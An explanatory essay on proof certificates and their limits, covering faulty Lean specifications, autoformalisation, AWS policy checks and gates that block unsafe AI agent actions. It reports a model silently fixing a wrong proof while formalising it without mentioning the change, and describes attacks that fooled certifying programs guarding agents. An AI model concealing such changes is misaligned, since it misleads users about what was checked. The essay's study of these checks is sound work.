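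This mistake is fairly harmless, because anyone who tries to prove the faulty statement will fail and may well notice why. A statement that is true but not the one intended is more dangerous.

Suppose we want a certificate that a program sorts every list, and we require only that its output be in order:

```
def sort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (l : List Nat) : (sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
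  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program on the first line always returns an empty list. An empty list has no items out of order, so the theorem is true and the proof is valid, but the program is useless.

We could add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, but this is still too loose if it ignores repeats, because a program could then turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The output has to be a rearrangement of the input:

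```
(sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort l).Perm l
```

`Perm` means that two lists contain the same items the same number of times. Each list of whole numbers now has only one output that meets the specification, so a program with this certificate does sort them. For customer records sorted by surname, two people called Smith could still come out in either order. The specification also doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program that tries every arrangement until it finds one in order would meet it, even though a list of 30 different numbers has about 10³² arrangements.

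### Faults in published Lean problems

Specialists make such mistakes too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Its programs flagged 4,833 possible faults and certified 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These counts don't give an error rate, because many of the sets are copies of one another and the same fault can appear several times.

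Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0 and (2 − 3) + 3 = 3. Dividing by zero gives 0. Other faults are omissions. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but its Lean version contained only the inequality. In another problem, the English itself was wrong because its author had swapped two variables in the solution of an equation, so a faithful translation would be false.

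A statement can also be *vacuous*, meaning it is automatically true because its assumptions can never hold. An earlier version of one problem about repeating patterns had this fault.

Translation mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are especially likely to be certified. Suppose a model translates 100 hard problems, 90 of them correctly, and turns the other ten into easy ones by mistake. If a prover solves 10% of the hard problems and 90% of the easy ones, it produces nine certificates for the intended statements and nine for the wrong ones. Half the certificates are then misleading, although only 10% of the translations were wrong. The error rate among proved statements can therefore be much higher than the error rate measured across all translations.

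### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that many of the proofs came with Lean versions and that more would follow. According to Buzzard, around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, though he also gives a figure of 290 theorems, which would be 40% of 722. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%.

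In about 38 of the 290 cases, or 13%, the Lean code doesn't state the main theorem of the paper. Buzzard's example is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some of the formalisations were finished. But a reader who saw a Lean file beside the paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

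OpenAI's release also provides some evidence in favour of certificates. Three of its papers have been withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A complete formalisation would have exposed the error.

Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not done the necessary tests for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

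Sometimes this test is easy. One of the papers takes 199 pages to prove that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a result since superseded by the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. This is the best case for a certificate, since an expert can check what was proved by reading nine lines instead of 199 pages.

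### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

A short statement may depend on long definitions. Mathlib is reliable partly because human experts check what goes into it, but it doesn't yet cover everything mathematicians want to state. Buzzard describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

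The classification of finite simple groups is a larger case. It is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The original proof of the classification runs to tens of thousands of pages. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced a proof in Lean. The file with the final statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

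He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This sounds circular but has some force, because if the code had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and unprovable. The argument is weaker for definitions that are too broad. If one entry covered every simple group, the theorem would be trivial but still provable. Specialists don't seem to suspect such an error here. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's work, which also found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

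### Translating a proof or finding another one

*Autoformalisation* is machine translation from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks that share this name. In the first, the AI is given a correct Lean statement of a theorem and a written proof, and it succeeds if it produces any Lean proof of that theorem. In the second, the AI must translate a whole text, including its definitions and arguments, without changing the meaning. Success at the first, easier task shows that the theorem is true, but not that the written proof is correct.

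Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked for it in Lean. The model corrected the mistake without mentioning the change and returned a valid Lean proof. A student who took that result as a check on the original argument would wrongly conclude that the argument was correct.

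This happens because such systems typically revise their Lean code until the kernel accepts it, using the written proof as a guide. If the written proof is wrong, they can finish only by finding a different proof.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The same issue arose with a much more important result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether their solutions can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions can blow up when a suitable external force acts on the fluid. It released a written paper and a Lean proof.

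Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean-checked theorem is proved, but they dispute whether the Lean code verifies the argument in the paper. They found places where the code and the argument differ.

One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns a function F and a second function obtained from it. The paper controls the first m derivatives of the second function using m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean result requires m + 5, so it is weaker. Both proofs sum infinitely many terms, one for each frequency k. In the paper, the terms shrink like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite. In the Lean proof, they shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires the extra derivative.

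A later bound on the effect of pressure differs more between the paper and the Lean version. The Lean bound contains a quantity that the paper's bound lacks, and neither can easily replace the other. The Lean proof also uses a different argument, partly because it avoids a published theorem that the written proof cites.

These differences don't affect the main theorem, because the Lean proof uses its own lemmas to reach it. They do matter to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 for something else, because Lean has not checked the paper's version. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they recommend that it go through ordinary peer review, which seems right. OpenAI may not have promised to check every step of the written proof, since its description of the code refers to formalisations of "the results presented in" the papers.

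GPT-6 Astra reported each of these discrepancies after about three minutes when the researchers asked it to look for them. Confirming them by hand was slow and delicate.

### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on faithful translation. A textbook might define n as the smallest whole number for which a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers, then set r = 1/(n + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists.

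There is no smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. A careless translation into Lean can hide this. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the translation gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity even though the original statement was meaningless.

A faithful translator would have to determine whether n exists, and for equations with enough unknowns this is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program ever stops. The paper measures difficulty with the *Solvability Complexity Index*, which counts how many limits a problem needs. The halting problem needs one, because we can run a program for longer and longer and answer "it never stops" until it stops. The answers eventually become right, though we can't tell when.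 A problem with an index of 2 needs a limit of such limits, and so on.

Bastounis and colleagues construct a version of the textbook example with index exactly n for every whole number n from 2 upwards. A translator that handled all of these versions would therefore have to solve problems harder than any with a finite index. Bastounis and colleagues mean this when they say informally that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem.

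The theorem covers only a translator that must always return either a faithful translation or a verdict that none exists. It doesn't apply to a translator that may also reply "I can't tell whether n exists", much as the theorems on inevitable hallucination don't apply to a model that may abstain. A translator could also add "suppose that n exists" to the Lean statement as an explicit assumption and leave the reader to judge that assumption. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a translator will often have to admit that it doesn't know, but they regard building a trustworthy one as a major open problem, not an impossibility.

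*From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) builds on this result. It treats an ambiguous sentence as a set of possible formal readings and requires the system to have a stated policy for handling them.

*Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes how a mathematician and his collaborators formalised several long research papers in two to three weeks. One theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines. For that project, Armstrong gave his AI agents several papers and told them to pick the proof that was most convenient to formalise, so he wasn't aiming to reproduce one written argument. He does have the agents write the most important statements in Lean and then "freeze" them, so that nobody can later weaken a theorem to make it provable. Freezing also preserves any mistake a statement already contains.

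### Which Navier–Stokes problem?

There is also a debate, unrelated to Lean, about whether OpenAI solved the intended problem. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an external force. Charles Fefferman's official problem statement from 2000 allows a force in option C, and OpenAI's proof uses a force contrived for the purpose.

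Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol then proved that OpenAI's construction can't be improved to use an *analytic* force, a particularly smooth kind. A force of zero is analytic, so the method cannot settle the version without a force, which is the one most experts care about. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago concludes that "the Clay Problem is settled" but that the main problem is not.

Not everyone finds the forced version artificial. Diego Córdoba, whose method with Luis Martínez-Zoroa led to the blow-up results, points out that all known fluids are under some external force. Still, the episode resembles the sorting program that returned an empty list, but here the loophole was in a carefully written English statement that specialists had studied for 25 years, so a perfect translation into Lean would have kept it.

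### How often translations are wrong

In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured how translating ordinary logic questions into a formal language affects accuracy. Five models answered each question directly, then translated it for Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true. The table shows their accuracy on two of the four question sets. ProofWriter's questions are close to symbolic logic, and FOLIO's use more natural English.

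| Model | FOLIO, direct | FOLIO, with Z3 | ProofWriter, direct | ProofWriter, with Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94.5% | 50.0% | 88.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.3% | 59.6% | 80.6% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5% | 52.0% | 94.2% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.1% | 56.3% | 49.0% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 90.2% | 73.2% | 40.6% | 75.4% |

On FOLIO, every model did much worse with the Z3 solver than without it. Z3's deductions are exact, so most of the loss presumably came from the input the models gave it. On ProofWriter, the solver helped the models that were weak at reasoning and one that was already strong.

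One sentence from the study shows how a translation can go wrong: "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed." It is unclear whether someone who studies math but doesn't work hard will succeed. A formal translation can express only one of the two readings, and the models' translations varied.

These models are old, and translation has improved greatly since. A small model described in *MathForm* (2026) passed a syntax check on 88% of problems and a check for consistent meaning on 72%, averaged over six test sets. Code that compiles may therefore still be an incorrect translation.

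A Meta project showed how far a formal statement can be from the one that was meant. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. The project reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI models.

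Quanta Magazine contrasts that project with the formalisations of late summer and autumn, such as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts accepted. The improvement is real, but those theorems were famous and attracted expert attention, so we can't infer from them how often a current model would mistranslate an ordinary user's question.

### Checking the translation

One common remedy is *back-translation*, in which a model translates the formal statement back into English and someone compares the result with the original. This can fail for the faulty version of Fermat's theorem. A model might render it as "for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ", which many readers would accept as Fermat's theorem because the error about 0 isn't visible in the English. *FormalRx* (2026) also warns that back-translation can obscure mistakes and that methods based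 on it often have low recall.

A stricter version translates the English into formal language a second time and uses a program to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), which used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on written rules, translations that failed this test showed between 1.4 and 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. The test therefore helps identify translations to distrust, but a translation can pass and still be wrong if the model misreads the rule the same way both times.

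Specifications can be checked with test cases, just as programs can. Trying the first sorting specification on the input 3, 1, 2 would have shown that it accepts an empty list as output. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics by probing what follows from a formal statement. Testing the faulty version of Fermat's theorem with all three numbers equal to 0 would expose the error. But the tester has to think of trying 0, and no finite set of tests covers every way a statement can be wrong.

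A model can also look for faults in a formalization. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports one such search. Its Lean theorems assumed several published results without proof, and the researchers worried that this might make the theorems vacuous. They had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove something stronger than they thought possible, or to refute one of the assumptions. The agent didn't prove the stronger result, but it found wrong claims in two of the published sources. The researchers then replaced the assumed results one by one with Lean proofs. A search like this can reveal a fault, but failing to find one doesn't show that there is none.

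Differences between repeated translations of the same question can also help identify doubtful ones. Ganguly and colleagues had models translate each question several times and measured how much the structure of the translations varied. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, one such measure ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 93% of the time. On questions that also needed general knowledge, the figure was only 74%. Combining several measures and declining the most doubtful cases cut errors by 14% to 100%, depending on the task. Developers use the same kind of selective answering for ordinary chatbots, and in both settings it can miss errors that a model makes consistently.

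Human review remains the usual standard for judging whether a formal statement matches the intended one. In *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI provers, mathematicians with Lean experience wrote and audited all 341 target statements, leaving only the proofs to the AI. Reviewers also need the context of a statement, because a textbook may fix its conventions many pages earlier. If its first chapter defines natural numbers as starting from 1, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't require x, y and z to be positive is correct on paper but false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) therefore supplies the surrounding context and any assumptions when labelling whether a translation is faithful.

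All these remedies bring probability back into a method that seemed to have removed it. Suppose a model mistranslates 5% of questions and a reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes without rejecting any good translations. About 1% of the remaining statements are still wrong, and even a perfect kernel would not reduce that figure. A developer could bound it using conformal prediction and a set of labelled translations, but the bound would assume that new questions resemble the old ones. It would also need to cover the statements that end up proved, since accidental simplifications may be more common among them.

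Proof checking at least narrows the uncertainty to the statement, which people can read and which may be far shorter than the proof. Mathematicians also reuse the same definitions in many theorems, so a mistake in Mathlib's definition of a prime number would soon cause visible problems. A specification that a model writes for one user's question gets no such scrutiny unless the user, or someone the user trusts, can read it.

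## What a certificate can cover outside mathematics

The certificate for 8,051 settles the question completely, because the answer depends only on the number. Most questions people ask a chatbot also depend on documents, company rules or events, so a certificate settles only part of the answer. The table starts with the claims that a certificate settles most fully.

| Claim | What a program can check | What the user takes on trust |
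|---|---|---|
| These 12 invoices add up to $4,310 | The addition | The 12 figures, and that no invoice is missing |
| This program sorts every list | That the code meets its specification | The specification, the compiler and the hardware |
| This policy entitles the customer to a refund | That the conclusion follows from the formal rules | The translation of the policy, and the facts of the case |
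| The lease contains this sentence | That the sentence appears in a particular file | That the file is genuine, complete and current |
| This person was born on 3 July | That a named record gives that date | The record |

The order reflects how much of the user's question the check leaves unanswered, which has little to do with how hard the check is. Searching a file for a sentence is far easier than proving that a program sorts, but it leaves more unanswered, because a tenant usually wants to know more than whether a sentence appears in a file.

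### Calculations and programs

A program can repeat an addition exactly, but it can't detect that the model misread one of the invoices. Longer calculations also need reasoning between the sums. *Safe* (2025), a framework for checking mathematical reasoning by language models, translates the claim in each step into Lean and searches for a proof. It improved several models' results on several sets of mathematics problems. It also provides 30,809 formal statements from such steps for testing theorem provers.

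A step with a proof is correct if it was translated correctly into formal language, but a step without a proof may also be correct. A score based on all the steps is therefore useful evidence about a solution but doesn't certify it. Even if every step is correct, the solution may answer the wrong problem.

For software, the proof covers every input the specification allows. Parno (2026), in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, describes how Amazon proves parts of its Nitro Isolation Engine correct. The engine keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, so a rare bug could matter a great deal. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) presents a tool that turns existing test sets into proof tasks, which catch faulty programs that the tests miss.

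### Consequences of written rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

1. Language models translate the policy into variables and logical rules, which the company's experts can review and correct.
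2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion.
3. A solver, the same kind of program as Z3, compares the three translations. By default, all three must agree.
4. The solver then tests the conclusion against the rules and premises. The answer is *valid* if the conclusion has to be true, *invalid* if it has to be false, and *satisfiable* if it could be either.

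One example is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credit, which costs $0.60 per dollar, but using credit limits the discount to 25%. A tax of 10% applies to the "final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no.

With the smaller discount, the fee is $38.125, and the visitor can pay $15 of it with credit that costs $9. The visitor then spends $32.125 before tax and about $35.34 after it, which is less than the $35.75 the visit costs without credit. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable". Two older Claude models had accepted the chatbot's answer, which seems right if credit is ignored.

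This is a good use of a solver, because people and language models easily overlook such combinations of rules. The result still depends on how the models translated "final expense". If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.125, the same purchase would cost about $35.94, which is over the budget. The solver can't determine which reading the park intended.

A certificate also doesn't cover anything the rules have no variable for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim they can hand in homework late. The service might mark the claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

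### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (August 2025) announced the service's launch and advertised up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026) repeated the figure without defining it. Most readers would probably take it to mean that the service recognises 99% of correct answers, or that 99% of its verdicts are right.

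The closest published figure measures something else. An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions and answers about written policies, three times each. These are the results of the 1,689 decisions:

| | Answer was valid | Answer was not valid |
|---|---|---|
| Service approved it | 169 | 10 |
| Service did not approve it | 962 | 548 |

The paper defines "soundness" as one minus the share of *all* decisions that are wrong approvals, which gives 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. In the same table, the service recognised only 14.9% of the valid answers, its ordinary accuracy was 42.4%, and 10 of the 179 answers it approved (5.6%) were wrong.

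This is much weaker than logical soundness. A service that approved everything would score 99% if the chatbot were right 99% of the time.

An and colleagues chose the measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely a request is to get a wrong approval. They report the low recognition rate and argue that a chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to a person. That design is reasonable for a bank or an airline. The advertisement is much less reasonable, because a customer who reads an approval needs to know how often approvals are wrong.

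The certificate method's advantage over a purely statistical check was also fairly small. When three calls to a language model judged each answer and all had to agree, 7.6% of approvals were wrong. This statistical check recognised 32.4% of the valid answers, more than twice as many as the certificate method.

Those tests used policies that nobody had reviewed after translation. In a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of expert review raised the share of valid answers the system recognised from 25% to 45.5% and cut the number of invalid answers it approved from two to none. However, only 18 of the 62 test answers were invalid, and the reviewers had used some of the tests while correcting the rules.

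A more cautious translation can restrict errors to one direction, either too strict or too weak. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A model might translate this as requiring any valid credential, certificates from both sides, or certificates plus a signed token. If the company will enforce the rule, a translation that is too strict is safe because it lets no violation through. A translation that is too weak is safe when someone else will rely on the rule, since it adds no guarantee beyond the original.

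One method orders the candidate translations from strict to weak and asks a language model about each step between neighbours. The selected translation is provably safe if the language model never wrongly accepts a step. In one study, experts judged all 20 selections safe, whereas a majority vote among translations was unsafe in 25% of cases. With only 20 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, and in a further test of 152 statements, at least three selections were unsafe.

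### Quotations and records

A *provenance certificate* shows where a piece of text came from. It could contain a quotation, its position in a document, and a *hash* of the file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. If the publisher has digitally signed the hash, a program can confirm that the quotation appears in the exact version the publisher released.

This would eliminate invented quotations, but it would not show that the quoted passage supports the answer or rule out a later document that cancels the passage, like the amendment in the tenant's folder.

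Suppose a model gives a little-known person's birthday as 3 July and attaches a digitally signed entry from the national register of births. A program can confirm that the signature matches the register's key and that the entry contains this name and date. The user still has to trust that the clerk recorded the right date, that nobody stole the signing key, and that the entry is about this person rather than someone else with the same name.

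The certificate therefore establishes only that the register gives 3 July as the birthday of a person with this name. If a hospital's records gave 4 July, a second model could supply an equally good certificate for that date. At most one of the dates would be right, but both certificates would be valid because each establishes only what a record says. A model can make this limit clear by adding "according to the register" to its answer, which would satisfy many users.

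### Proofs about a chatbot's evidence

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) draws a *trust boundary* between the work of language models and the work that Lean can check. Below the boundary, models write an answer, split it into claims and judge whether documents support each claim. Above it, Lean checks the calculations and rules that use those judgements. For example, Lean can confirm that the claims judged to be supported make up exactly 82.3% of an answer by weight, but it can't confirm that a diagnosis is right, because that would need a formal description of the world.

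The system has three main families of certificate:

- A *grounding certificate* labels each claim as supported by the documents, contradicted by them, both or neither. It proves that the system released the answer only if the contradicted share was below a limit.
- A *sensitivity certificate* bounds how far a declared set of rewordings can change the similarity score between a query and a document.
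- An *action certificate* proves that each step an agent took met the conditions somebody had set for it in advance.

Koomullil illustrates the first with made-up figures for a patient who may need the blood thinner apixaban. The documents support 11 of the answer's 12 claims, or 92% by weight. The remaining claim is that the patient's kidney function, measured at 22, is within the drug's range, but the label requires at least 25. A system that only measured support might release this answer. The grounding certificate blocks it because the documents contradict 8% of the answer, which is over the 5% limit. The system then drops the false claim and releases the rest, with a warning about the dose.

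A certificate can never cover five kinds of judgement. The user has to trust that rewordings keep their meaning, that the models judge support correctly, that the list of claims represents the answer faithfully, that confidence in each reasoning step is justified, and that repeated samples are independent. The documents may also be wrong. Koomullil writes that "RAG against propaganda still produces well-grounded propaganda", and the same applies to RAG against papers about bixonimania.

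In the test of grounding certificates, the system blocked all 264 answers in which Koomullil had planted a contradiction. It also blocked 6.4% of 203 unaltered answers at the most lenient setting and 22.7% at the setting registered in advance. A much simpler method, which blocked an answer only if GPT-5 found a strong contradiction, caught 97.7% of the altered answers and wrongly blocked 4.4% of the unaltered ones. Most of the success therefore seems to have come from GPT-5's judgement, which lies below the trust boundary. All six hypotheses passed, but Koomullil had rewritten three of them after earlier runs.

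Sensitivity certificates are most useful when edits that change a text's meaning move its numerical representation further than harmless rewordings do. With the two representations tested, this was true of only 30% and 20% of short questions, but of 100% and 98% of 64 longer paragraphs. The proven bound holds in either case, but for most short questions it is too loose to distinguish a harmless rewording from a change in meaning.

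Koomullil tested action certificates on agents managing files by inserting 18 unsafe actions, such as deleting another user's file. The certificates blocked 12 of them (67%), well short of the 95% target, while a list of forbidden commands blocked five. The certificates missed the target even though the proof behind them is as strong as any in the system and uses no axioms.

The gate enforced every condition it had, but nobody had written the conditions that would have stopped the six missed actions. Five were deletions within a permitted limit of five, and the sixth moved a recently changed file in a task whose conditions didn't mention the age of files being moved. The faulty sorting specification had the same problem, but here real files were at risk.

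### When a false claim triggers an action

Small error rates matter more when an agent takes many steps. When Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, launched the agent-control service Greenlight in December 2026, he calculated that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% chance of success (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The figure is 36.8% if the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. Greenlight uses automated reasoning to block agent actions that break a company's rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

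Software can enforce a rule perfectly and still allow a violation if it relies on false information from a model. Suppose a company allows payments only to approved suppliers, and a model misreads an invoice and identifies a fraudulent sender as an approved supplier. If the software that enforces the rule relies on the model's output, the payment goes through.

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes *evidence-carrying agents* to prevent this. The model can suggest an action, but its own statements can't establish the facts that would permit it. Each type of action has conditions. For a click on a web page, the button must exist, match the task and come from a safe source. Separate programs examine the page's code, its visible text and the description it provides for screen readers, and issue certificates for the conditions they can confirm. A gate then allows the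 action, blocks it or asks the user.

These certificates are weaker than a Lean proof. Each records that a particular program supports a particular condition, with a confidence score, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly do not treat it as proof that the condition is true. They instead bound the chance that the gate allows an action because of unsupported claims:

chance of a wrongly allowed action ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

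Here δ_schema is the chance that the list omits a condition that matters, and δ_impl is the chance that something bypasses the gate. For each unsupported condition p, ε_p is the chance that a program certifies it anyway. The bound holds because an action with an unsupported condition can go ahead only if the list is incomplete, something bypasses the gate, or at least one certificate is wrong. The chance that at least one of these failures occurs is at most the sum of their chances, whether or not they are independent.

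Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a missing condition and a 0.1% chance of a bypass, and the action depends on two unsupported conditions, each with a 1% chance of a false certificate. The bound is

0.5% + 0.1% + 1% + 1% = 2.6%

Out of 1,000 such actions, the gate would wrongly allow at most 26 on average. The bound is only as reliable as the four numbers that go into it, which have to come from experiments. Like the conformal guarantees, it applies a theorem to measured error rates.

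The first number, δ_schema, looks the hardest to keep small. Experts listed 50 conditions for 12 new tools, and GPT-5.4 found only 46% of them when asked to write the lists itself, or 88% under looser matching. Zhang and colleagues use the stricter figure to put δ_schema at 54% for these automatic lists, which would raise the bound in the example to 56.1%. Further attacks on the lists, followed by expert review that took less than a minute per tool, raised the share of conditions found to 100%. This result is encouraging, but it shows only that the lists contained every condition those experts had thought of.

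Their tests of the gate were more successful:

| Test | Unsafe actions allowed | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 attacks on the certifying programs, before fixes | 15% | not given |
| 1,700 attacks, after four fixes | 0 | 0.22% |
| 140 unsafe tasks, with certificates from real page content | 0 | 2.67% |
| Unsafe tasks among 120 in a web browser | 0 | 4.3% |

The fixes addressed the kinds of attack in the test, so the second row is weak evidence about attacks nobody has tried yet. It does show that consulting several sources helps. In 400 of the 1,700 attacks, the program reading the screen-reader description was fooled, but the other programs prevented the action. When the gate relied on only one source, 40% of attacks based on false beliefs got through. An attacker who controls every source at once could defeat this protection.

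Zhang and colleagues also report no unsafe actions in 7,488 recorded tasks, but they assumed in that test that every certificate was correct, so it only confirms that the gate follows its rules. By comparison, GPT-5.4 allowed 99% of unsafe actions when asked to judge whether each was safe, and its best variant allowed 79%. The gate makes the agent somewhat less useful, letting it complete 85.7% of harmless tasks in the browser test.

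### A formal model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes certificates for an AI system's effects on the world. In its framework, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can also be a bound on the probability of harm.

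For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification would require blood sugar to stay above a dangerously low level. The verifier would have to show that the controller never chooses a dose that breaks this requirement in the model.

No proof can show that the world model is true. If an infection changes how a patient responds to insulin, the patient's blood sugar can fall to a dangerous level while the certificate remains valid. Mathematics can establish what follows from a description of the body, but experiments are needed to check whether that description is accurate. The birthday example has the same problem on a much smaller scale, since the register entry is also a description that might be wrong.

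Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the model, but they reply that the model need not be exact or cover the whole world. It can include uncertainty, for example by allowing a wide range of responses to insulin, so that the proof holds for every patient within the range. People can inspect and test the model's assumptions, which they can't easily do with those inside a neural network. A pump could also compare its readings with the model's predictions and switch to a simple, cautious program when they diverge.

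This reply is convincing for systems such as pumps, aircraft and power grids, where engineers already have well-tested equations and know roughly how wrong they can be. It is much less convincing for an assistant that advises millions of people on any subject, because nobody knows how to write down the range of ways those people might respond. Widening the range also makes the proof harder, and a model that included every possibility would allow no useful action.

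## The argument over requiring a certificate before trusting an answer

The main advocates of requiring certificates have particular uses in mind, above all software. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some uses need every answer to be right.
2. A statistical guarantee covers only an average over many answers.
3. A program can check a certificate without trusting whoever produced it.
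4. AI has made certificates cheap to produce.
5. In those uses, people should therefore accept an answer only if it comes with a certificate.

In *AI for software engineering*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Meyer (2025) argues that professional software has to be correct and that a model producing the most likely answer can't ensure this. He returned to the theme in a talk to the ACM in May 2026. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) adds that a small proof-checking kernel removes the need to trust the AI and that AI is making proof practical. Meijer (2026) takes the strictest position. His *Return of the Theorem* argues that an AI agent should take no action until a formal check has shown the action to be safe.

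### Which uses need every answer to be right

Meyer writes that there are essentially two kinds of program, those that work and those that are useless. He applies this standard to "acute" software, whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and to the ordinary business software that companies depend on. He exempts "casual" software, such as a program that plans a dance club's events.

He also exempts much of what AI does outside programming. A tool that reads medical images is worth having if it makes fewer mistakes than the best human experts, and a translation with a few errors is far better than nothing for someone who can't read Korean. The medical example complicates the argument, because a missed tumour is at least as serious as a wrong bill. The difference seems to be that a program can have a proof, unlike a diagnosis. The premise is therefore more convincing if it covers only uses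 where errors have serious consequences and a certificate is also possible.

Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez supports Meyer's direction but argues that three of Meyer's premises are mathematically defective. One is that a program either works or is useless. Sepulveda-Jimenez argues that most business software is normally "almost correct", and that the useful question is how often it fails on the inputs it receives. This seems right for a billing program that mishandles one invoice in 100,000. Meyer partly concedes the point when he says that programs shipped with bugs still do something useful.

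A low average failure rate is much less reassuring when an attacker chooses the input. De Moura's example is Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption software OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of users and survived two years of code review. Ordinary users had no reason to send the malformed request that triggered the bug, so the program's failure rate in normal use was close to zero, but attackers could send that request as often as they liked.

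### Modules that fail together

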